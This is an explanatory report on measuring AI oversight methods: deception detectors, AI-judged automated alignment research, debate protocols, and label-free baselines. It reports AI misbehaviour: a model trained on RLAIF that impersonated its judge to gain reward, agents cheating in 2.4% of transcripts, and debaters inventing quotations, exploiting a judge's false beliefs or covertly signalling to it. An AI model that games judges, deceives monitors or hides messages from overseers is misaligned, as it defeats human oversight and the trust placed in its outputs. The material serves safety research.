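The researchers also tried detectors trained on other datasets, since a team may have no deception labels for its own task. The main drawback was more false alarms. At a sensitivity of 90%, the detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest responses from a Qwen model, while the transferred detectors flagged between 43% and 67%. With 10,000 honest responses, the expensive labellers would have to review at least 4,300 instead of 190. The transferred detectors did better on Llama, wrongly flagging between 3.7% and 14% of honest responses, compared with 0.3% for the detector trained on DolusChat.

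This comparison still uses labels from the target task, because the researchers measured the 90% sensitivity on DolusChat. A team without those labels wouldn't know which threshold catches 90% of lies. It could set the threshold on the other dataset, but might catch far fewer lies than it expected.

A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged response without further review, so it needs no trusted labellers during fine-tuning. It still needs their labels to train the detector. It worked about as well as the full scheme when false alarms were rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that DolusChat is somewhat contrived, since a monitor that reads the text can easily find the lies. They want to test probes on cases where the text doesn't contain the relevant information. Those cases would also be much harder for the trusted labellers to judge.

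### Automated researchers and their graders

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers, by Chen and colleagues, used AI judges to grade much of the agents' work. The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing). For each failure, they tried to raise a small model's scores on three to five public benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. The share of the gap to a perfect score closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

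Some benchmarks apply fixed rules, such as comparing an answer with a key. Others use an AI judge to grade free text or multi-turn transcripts. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test brought out the intended behaviour. This would catch gross mistakes, but if 5% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels 28% of the time.

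For deception, the agents optimised three parts of MASK, which counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer to a neutral question. The best method closed 82% of the gap by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to the neutral question. This is a reasonable way to make a model more honest, but it is also almost exactly what MASK measures, so the score alone can't show whether the model became more honest or only more consistent.

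For each failure, the researchers withheld a benchmark that tested the same behaviour in different scenarios, subject areas or formats. On all ten withheld benchmarks, the method that scored best on the agents' benchmarks beat the untrained model. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't just fitted the details of the benchmarks they could see.

Testing on a single withheld benchmark can still overstate how well a method generalises. In a separate experiment, the agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. It also closed 69.4% on the withheld benchmark, but on two others that the agents hadn't optimised for, the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%.

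The final audit played no part in choosing these methods. It used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | Petri score, before and after | Gap closed on Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 → 2.1 | 86% |
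| Deception | 82% | 7.5 → 5.7 | 28% |

*Petri scores are for three-turn conversations. The last column is the fall in the score as a share of its distance from 1.*

The two percentages are only roughly comparable because their scales differ, but the deception results were much more favourable on the benchmarks than in the audit. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard also did as well on Petri as the top-ranked method. Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including a limit to how much can be learned from these benchmarks.

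Petri added new scenarios, but its graders weren't independent of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code. Claude models searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Without a check by people or an unrelated system, this figure measures only the cheating that Claude recognised.

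Preference leakage is probably a small problem here, because the rules banned training on answers written by Claude or any larger model, and most methods used the small model's own responses. Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. If Claude models fail to detect some form of deception, the auditor is unlikely to generate a scenario that tests for it, and the judge is unlikely to penalise it. The benchmarks that use fixed rules give some protection, but only against behaviour that a rule already covers. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri is only a proxy for real-world misalignment and that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

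In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But this time Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly, over more than 50 attempts. That made Petri a validation set, so the 65% result needs to be confirmed on a test that was not used in the search.

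## Debate before a weaker judge

An AI judge grading an answer alone can miss any flaw it doesn't check for. Debate gives a second model an incentive to point out such flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a judge picks the winner. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport, because each debater gains by pointing out problems with the other's answer.

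The judge's choice is the only reward, so training needs no answer key. Whether training rewards the truth depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

### What the theory proves

The theoretical argument in "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a fast computer program. On its own, the program can solve only easy problems. If one model gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

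Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice divides it again. After 40 rounds only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

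The judge must still get that last question right, and the debaters choose which question it is. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. If Alice claims there are 26, she can always put the extra prime in the half that contains 91 and count everything else correctly. Bob can only challenge the false half, which leads to 91, where the judge rules against him. If Alice gives the true count, Bob can win by disputing 91. This judge is wrong about one number in a hundred, but the debater defending the false total wins every time. Debate leaves the judge with much less to decide, but the judge has to be reliable on every question that a clever opponent could reach.

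The honest debater may also have to do an enormous amount of computation. Alice, for example, has to count the primes in each half. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest debater in the original theory could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

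*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* sets out one of these protocols, which explicitly models human judgement as an oracle. If the critic challenges a step, the judge settles it by sampling the oracle repeatedly and never examines the other steps. The correct verdict is, by definition, the one that the oracle's answers lead to, so the proof can't show that those answers are true.

The paper also identifies a risk that judge accuracy doesn't measure. A debater can often win with any of several acceptable claims, and can use its choice among them to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. Even if each round reveals very little, the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

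### Where the answer key returns

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters often instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. This guarantees a disagreement and tests whether the honest debater wins, but it requires an answer key.

Irving and colleagues tested debate with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could argue for the most convincing wrong digit.

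Irving and colleagues used the answer key to assign the roles, train the judge in advance and score the results. They warned against training the judge together with the debaters, since this would use the answer key during the game, which debate is supposed to avoid. Most of the successful lies were that the digit was an eight or a nine, while the judge's errors on random pixels were more scattered. This is probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't show that a stroke of the eight was missing.

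Scoring the judge against an answer key is ordinary grading, but it becomes tuning if a team uses the scores to choose the number of debate turns, the judge's prompt or which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to keep.

Judge accuracy can also mislead a team that has an answer key. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that believes whatever the model says. Because current models usually tell the truth, this judge would be very accurate but provide no oversight.

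They propose measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Each p is the probability the judge gives to an answer after a model has argued for it. If these are 0.8 for the true answer and 0.6 for the false one, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29, so arguing for the true answer earns more reward. Without an answer key, a team could calculate the size of the difference between two answers but not its sign. Truth probes trained without labels have the same problem.

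In a small test on 100 school maths questions, debate had the highest average difference. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it, did worse than the judge answering alone.

### Imitating a judge who knows less

As in weak-to-strong training, experimenters have to simulate a gap in ability that doesn't exist yet. The digit experiment did this by giving the debaters more information than the judge, instead of better reasoning.

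A common version of the experiment hides a text from the judge and lets the debaters quote from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate beat consultancy in several of these experiments, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence. This design does not test a judge who can see everything but not understand it, such as an engineer reading a 100,000-line system. It also usually gives the debaters genuine quotations to offer as proof, which they might not have in real use.

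Using a weaker model as the judge comes closer to creating a gap in reasoning ability between the judge and the debaters. But the gap may be small, and the models may share errors because they have often learned from similar data. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a real gap by giving some debaters a calculator that the judge lacked, but only in arithmetic.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many combinations of judge and debater. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The paper then estimated how often oversight would succeed if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, up to a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating of general ability. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for three other oversight games. These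 projections are based on questions with known answers and assume that the debaters oppose each other rather than collude.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers. One model writes an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for two rounds, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. Neither has to argue for an answer it didn't choose, so running the debate doesn't require an answer key. In the main baseline, the first model defends its answer with no critic.

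The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The score was macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one score for correct answers and another for incorrect answers, then averages the two.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
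| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

*The last two results are not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

The size of the gain depends a lot on the baseline. For the first pair, a simpler judge prompt reduced it to 7.3 points, and a judge as strong as the debaters reduced it to 3.3. With both changes it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The gain shrank because the judge scored higher without debate, while its score with debate stayed about the same.

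Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This rule fits all five pairs, but they derived it from those same pairs. They advise teams to compare the critic with the judge on their own tasks before relying on debate. That comparison needs an answer key, which the teams that most need debate don't have.

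A team could measure some of the other results without a key. On the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the critic's opening position. A team could learn from this that dropping the later speeches would change few verdicts, but not whether those verdicts were right. It could also read transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that involved checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Identifying the correct verdicts requires a key, but a team could calculate the share across all verdicts without one.

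The answer key can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to make the judge approve 90% of incorrect programs, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both endpoints. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the tests required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge approved them, and the tests marked them wrong. A review that used the debate transcripts flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, though the exact number is uncertain because AI models did most of the reviewing.

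### Training with the judge's verdict

Better labels don't guarantee that a model trained on them will improve, because the model can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge was a smaller model, kept fixed during training, that voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

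In the baseline, which had no Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. With debate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and Alice's accuracy held up.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
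| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key (the ceiling) | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The debate rewards did not use the key, but Kenton and colleagues used it to find each run's peak. They reported accuracy on the same validation answers, which probably makes all three figures a little too high.

This use of the key also favours the baseline over debate. As in weak-to-strong training, a team without a key wouldn't know when to stop, and stopping late lowers accuracy much more in the baseline than in debate. Debate's practical advantage could therefore be larger than two points. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak, but their evidence for that stability comes from accuracy curves, which can't be calculated without a key.

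The key also helped them see which protocols worked. Showing the judge two solutions at once, splitting solutions into numbered steps and using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice all failed to beat the baseline. Before they limited the length of Bob's criticism, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. A team without a key could have seen the long replies and the wins, but would have found it harder to tell whether Bob was misleading the judge or finding real mistakes. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results.

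Other warning signs were visible without a key. In the baseline, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and anyone reading Alice's solutions would have noticed the impersonation. The reward was not a useful warning sign, since it rises whether Alice gets better at maths or at deception.

The experiments with a deliberately weakened judge were less reassuring. Bob often invented quotations, and the judge believed them. Letting Alice reply improved both her accuracy and the judge's verdicts, whereas later speeches had added nothing in the May study. The May study used different judges and tasks and involved no training, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

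Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob directly on the answer key. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Training a critic to recognise errors therefore doesn't ensure that it can convince the judge of them.

### Human and AI judges

The theory is about human judges, but both of these studies used AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

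People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The result is encouraging evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but it doesn't reliably show how accurate debate makes people.

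AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these judges probably had the facts already, so debate gave them less new information than it gave people.

Without an answer key, the researchers could still have recorded which judges changed their minds and how confident they were. But confidence also rose after consultancy, with no gain in accuracy. In panels of three copies of the same AI judge, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. This difference shows conformity and can be measured without the key. The researchers needed the key to find that minority judges with the right answer changed it more often than those with the wrong one.

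The researchers wrote the key themselves and no subject expert checked it, so some correct changes of mind may have counted as errors.

### Questions with no agreed answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an earlier study by much of the same team, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate each other on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before a weaker AI judge. These questions had no answer key, so the researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy, but they could measure how often each model won and whether the judge was consistent.

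The clearest finding is that when debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Speaking second doesn't make a position more correct, so the judge's verdicts depended partly on something irrelevant. A team could test for this bias even on questions it can't answer, though a judge without it could still be wrong.

Debaters were also more persuasive when defending what they already believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. This makes another explanation plausible. If the judge and the debaters tend to share beliefs, a model will win more often when it argues for its own side because the judge already agrees. Shared errors would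 produce the same pattern on factual questions.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Like researchers who study truth probes, supporters of debate can reply that science has to start with known answers, and that success there is good evidence for harder cases. Debate could also plausibly work without an answer key, because finding one mistake is often easier than solving the whole problem. In the August result, debate passed a test it could have failed, which answers the serious worry that any judge weaker than the model would soon become useless under training.

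This is a reasonable argument for an extension claim, but maths is unusually favourable to debate. The judge can often settle a disputed calculation by checking a step, whereas an argument about whether a research plan is sound may end in another matter of opinion. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to recognise in such areas. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to less clear-cut tasks as an untested hypothesis.

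The greatest risk is a judge with a consistent false belief, like the one about 91. Average accuracy on maths problems is weak evidence of whether the judge holds such a belief elsewhere, and training rewards debaters for finding it. A more convincing test would finalise the protocol using one kind of checkable question, then score it once on another kind where the judge is known to hold false beliefs. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment comes closest to this, since many of its participants began with false beliefs. But its debaters weren't trained against those judges, so they hadn't learned which false beliefs were easiest to exploit.

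## Building a baseline that uses no oracle

A single final score on new questions measures how accurate a debate team's judge was, but not how much the debate contributed. To measure that, the team has to compare debate with a simpler method that it could also have built without an answer key. Truth probes, lie detectors and weak-to-strong methods need the same kind of comparison, which is only fair if both methods being compared had the same access to trusted labels.

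### The rule

For a no-oracle baseline, no trusted label on the target cases may influence training, tuning, selection or the decision to stop. In an experiment, the target cases are stand-ins with known answers, but the team treats them as if nobody could label them. Once the team has fixed every choice, it may score a sealed test once, covering every baseline and every version of the method in the same pass, from a list written beforehand. If the team adds another version after seeing the scores, it has used the test labels to help select that version.

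The sealed score measures the detector's performance on the benchmark's planted sabotage, so a good score doesn't show that the detector would catch sabotage that a model attempts unprompted.

A few-label baseline may use trusted labels but has to count all of them. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, complain that researchers often leave most of them out. Developers might put five labelled examples in a prompt and report that the model learned from five, even though they chose the prompt's wording using thousands more. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned few-shot learning". In "true" few-shot learning, the developers use only the five examples to make every choice about the method, including the prompt, the training objective and the model's architecture.

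### What to compare against

| Baseline | What a detector shows by beating it | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random probe | Training found a better direction than chance would | None, if a coin toss sets the sign |
| Prompt with randomly labelled examples | The method did more than show the model the format | None |
| Zero-shot prompt (no examples) | The method gets more out of the model than asking it does | None, if nobody tuned the wording on labels |
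| Weak supervisor alone | The student improved on its teacher | None, if the supervisor learned from none |
| Trusted judge alone | The detector adds to what the judge already knows | None, if the judge's training included none |
| Simple classifier | The method makes good use of its labels | As many as the method used |

Canavan and colleagues make a random probe by drawing its weights uniformly from all possible directions. They then use labels to choose its sign, as they do for CCS. The random probe is a good control because both probes get the same advantage from the labels. A team could also choose the random probe's sign by coin toss and compare the two scores to measure how much the labels helped.

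Randomly labelled examples are a surprisingly strong baseline. Shrivastava and colleagues put examples in the prompt with labels assigned at random, which showed the format of a question and answer but gave no information about which answers were right. Across their datasets, this closed 53–93% of the gap between a zero-shot prompt and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples. On school maths, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points to about 61%, while correct labels eventually reached about 68%. A team that compared its method only with a zero-shot prompt could therefore credit the method with a gain that came from the format. But randomly labelled examples lowered accuracy at guessing an author's gender, so it's worth running both the zero-shot and random-label baselines.

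The zero-shot prompt needs some care too. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy at about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original study of internal coherence maximisation (ICM). With many correct examples, they measured about 78%, compared with 80% in the original. The room for improvement was therefore about 3 points instead of 15. They aren't sure why their results differed, but the original prompts ended with a stray space, after which the model tended to continue with a number instead of a word. This problem can be found and fixed without labels by looking at the model's output.

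A weak supervisor is a no-oracle baseline only if it used no trusted labels. The one in EleutherAI's weak-to-strong experiment doesn't qualify, because it had learned from correct answers to the same task.

The trusted judge matters most for lie detectors, since a judge may catch a lie just by knowing the facts. Hopkins and colleagues found that a large prompted model beat every detector they had fine-tuned. The simple classifier is a baseline that uses a few labels, and any method that used labels, even just for tuning, should have to beat it.

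### When a prompt contains hidden labels

A prompted model can depend on labels even if nobody trained it for the task, because people may have used labels to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues found an example in the published code for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP has high "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet, but its developers had tuned the prompts and category names using ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. They reported that tuning the prompts alone had added 5% to accuracy. Trying a few prompts and keeping the one whose answers look best is a milder form of the same dependence, because the person reading the answers is acting as the oracle.

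A prompt copied from an earlier paper can make the baseline depend on that paper's labels, as a copied choice of layer can. Perez and colleagues advise teams to reselect any setting that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark.

The model may also have learned the answers during training. Canavan and colleagues use a model with no training after pretraining, which avoids training on people's ratings, but the pretraining data may still include test questions with their solutions. Writing the test cases after the model's training data cutoff is safer.

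### Choosing settings without labels

The simplest approach is to keep whichever version has the lowest training loss. This works if a low loss correlates with detecting the right thing, but a CCS probe can have a very low loss while tracking the word "Banana". With weak labels, the loss can keep falling as the model memorises the supervisor's mistakes.

Another option is to prefer the version whose verdicts are most consistent, either with one another or across random seeds and prompts. This needs a safeguard against trivial answers, because a detector that calls every transcript honest would be perfectly consistent across seeds. The consistency rule can also reveal the correct labels. In the version of TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions) that the ICM study used, the rule grouped the responses to each question by whether they shared the same correct label. For example,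 one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and several contradictory responses to it are all false. Grouping these responses revealed to the model that they were either all true or all false, and they couldn't all be true because they contradicted each other. Shrivastava and colleagues think this leak may explain some of ICM's accuracy on this dataset.

A team can also keep the version of the model that agrees best with held-out weak labels, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. EleutherAI's student models did well when it used this rule to decide when to stop training, but it didn't compare the rule with stopping at random, so the rule may not have helped. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared models chosen by agreement with weak labels to models with randomly chosen settings, on eight language datasets whose weak labels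 came mostly from simple rules such as keywords. The chosen models did no better, and both groups barely improved on the weak labels themselves. If a keyword rule makes the same mistake in the training and validation data, the version that agrees best with it is probably the one that learned the mistake.

Finally, the team can fix defaults in advance, such as the middle layer and 1,000 training steps. The defaults may be poor, and the team won't find out until the sealed test. It then has to resist reporting a better result it saw along the way. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM on the task of choosing the more helpful reply, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They point out that reporting 75% would be unfair, because a team without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

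None of these rules is reliable, so it's sensible to also report the average score over settings drawn at random from a list fixed in advance. A team that chose blindly would get this score on average. A label-free selection rule is worth using only if it beats this average, and the spread of scores shows how badly an unlucky choice could turn out.

### How much selection with labels adds

Researchers in three other areas of machine learning have measured what happens when they take away the labels used for selection. Perez and colleagues asked nine language models to complete facts, such as a person's birthplace. For each of 41 types of fact, they used five labelled examples to choose among about 12 wordings of the prompt. They tried two standard selection criteria, which both test how well the model predicts some of the examples after seeing others. The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 percentage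 points below the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most of the models, the chosen wording beat an average one only about 56% of the time. Using 40 examples instead of five didn't clearly help.

Some of that gap is probably luck, because Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its test accuracy. But they found much the same with ADAPET, a leading method for learning from a few examples. When they chose two of its settings using validation labels, it averaged 77.2 on a set of eight language tasks. When they chose using only the 32 training examples, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the criterion, and the average over all the settings was 73.9. At 73, ADAPET falls behind two older methods it had appeared to beat, which scored 74.1 and 76.8. (The older methods' developers may have had some help from validation labels too,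 so the true order is uncertain.)

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied something close to an extension claim. A model learns from labelled images in several domains, such as photographs and paintings, then has to classify images from a new domain, such as sketches. The paper compared nine training methods on seven datasets, using three ways of choosing the settings. The table shows two of these methods, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to learn only cues that work in every domain.

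| Labels used for selection | Ordinary training, average | IRM, average | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the new domain (the oracle) | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Selecting with the oracle added about 2 points on average and changed which of these two methods came out ahead. The reversal comes entirely from one dataset of coloured digits, in which the relationship between colour and label changes from domain to domain. On the other six datasets, ordinary training stayed ahead by nearly 2 points even with the oracle. On the digits, IRM could find a much better solution with some settings, but identifying those settings required labels from the new domain.

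Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They accept oracle selection as a way to study unfinished methods if researchers declare and limit it. They allowed 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings, and did not use the oracle to decide when to stop training. A safety team could adopt the same requirement by refusing to compare detectors until each has a written selection rule.

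In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues noticed that many researchers trained a model on 1,000 labelled pictures of house numbers but used about 7,000 more to tune the model's settings. A team that really had 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

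Oliver and colleagues also gave the baseline that ignored unlabelled images the same 1,000 rounds of tuning as the other methods. On a standard set of small photographs, an earlier paper had reported that unlabelled data cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. In their version, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gain fell from 22 points to 4. They used a different network, which accounts for some of the change, but much of the original gain seems to have come from a poor baseline. Unlabelled data still helped a lot on images of house numbers, where the best method cut the error rate from 12.8% to 5.4%.

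They then calculated that it takes nearly 20,000 validation labels to be 95% sure that a measured error rate is within one point of the truth. Many of the methods differed by about a point or less. Their formula covers the worst case. For a detector with a 5% error rate, a standard approximation gives about 1,800 labels, which is still more than the 1,000 used for training. In their experiments, a validation set a tenth the size of the training set was too small to tell the methods apart.

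Later work suggests that small validation sets can still be useful. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) reports that tuning with a limited labelling budget improved test results on four medical image datasets. So a few labels may be enough to improve one method's settings, even if they are too few to show which method is best.

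### Labels for tuning or for training

If a team has some trusted labels, it might do better to train on them than to use them for tuning. Zhu and colleagues tested this with methods designed to learn from weak labels. The methods beat the weak labels only when the researchers used correct labels to choose the methods' settings. On most datasets, a model trained directly on those correct labels did better than the methods once there were about 10 per category. With 50 per category, adding the weak labels improved accuracy by less than a point on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing such a method report how many correct labels ordinary training needs to match it.

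Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that these datasets were too easy. The crossover point, their term for the number of labels at which ordinary training catches up, was above 1,000 on two harder tasks. The two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest, because one of the harder tasks sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per category. The weak-label method also used labels. Zhang and colleagues used correct labels to decide when to stop training, and the people who wrote the method's labelling rules had first studied 250 labelled examples.

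The third new task, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, is more like safety monitoring because more than 90% of the sentences belong to one category. Even with all 200 validation labels, ordinary training was still about 5 points behind. For rare behaviour, getting "10 labels per category" can take a lot of labelling. If one transcript in a thousand contains sabotage, a team that samples at random would have to label about 10,000 transcripts to find ten cases, and all 10,000 belong in its label count.

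### Limiting what a test set gives away

Teams often want to check their progress against trusted labels more than once, but reusing the labels can inflate measured accuracy. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random features unrelated to the labels. They kept the 500 that seemed most useful in the training data and whose correlation with the label had the same sign in a separate test set (the holdout). A classifier built from those features had a measured accuracy above 63% on both sets, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

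Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the researcher's access to the holdout. When the researcher asks how well a detector does, the program compares the detector's average scores on the training set and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that the detector hasn't overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold that includes random noise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

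The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ideas the program can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, and proposes a version that answers just yes or no.

Short answers help because, as Dwork and colleagues show, answers carrying k bits in total multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2ᵏ. For a detector fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on 2,000 transcripts overstates the truth by more than 5 points is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. Ten yes-or-no answers multiply this bound by 1,024, to about 4.6%, which a team might accept. Ten exact scores carry about 110 bits, which pushes the bound far above 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

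A team without labelled training data can still use Thresholdout, because the first guess at a detector's score can come from anywhere, including weak labels. But weak labels will often give a poor guess, and each poor guess uses up some of the budget.

A reusable holdout limits leakage but doesn't remove dependence on the oracle. It keeps the reported score close to the detector's real accuracy on that kind of data, but if the team used its answers to choose a layer, that choice still depends on the oracle. Thresholdout is therefore useful for substitute claims and few-label baselines, but it can't make a method no-oracle.

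### A worked report

In an example with invented numbers, a team has built a probe to detect sabotage in coding transcripts and says the probe needs no labels. The team announces that the probe has an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for a zero-shot prompt. An auditor finds that the team used 200 labelled transcripts to choose the probe's layer, sign and prompt. The team then agrees to write down ten comparisons in advance and score them all on a sealed test set of 500 transcripts with planted sabotage and 500 honest ones.

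| Detector | How the team chose its settings | Trusted labels used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random probe | Coin toss for the sign | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random probe | Sign chosen with labels | 200 | 0.57 |
| Zero-shot prompt | First wording written | 0 | 0.66 |
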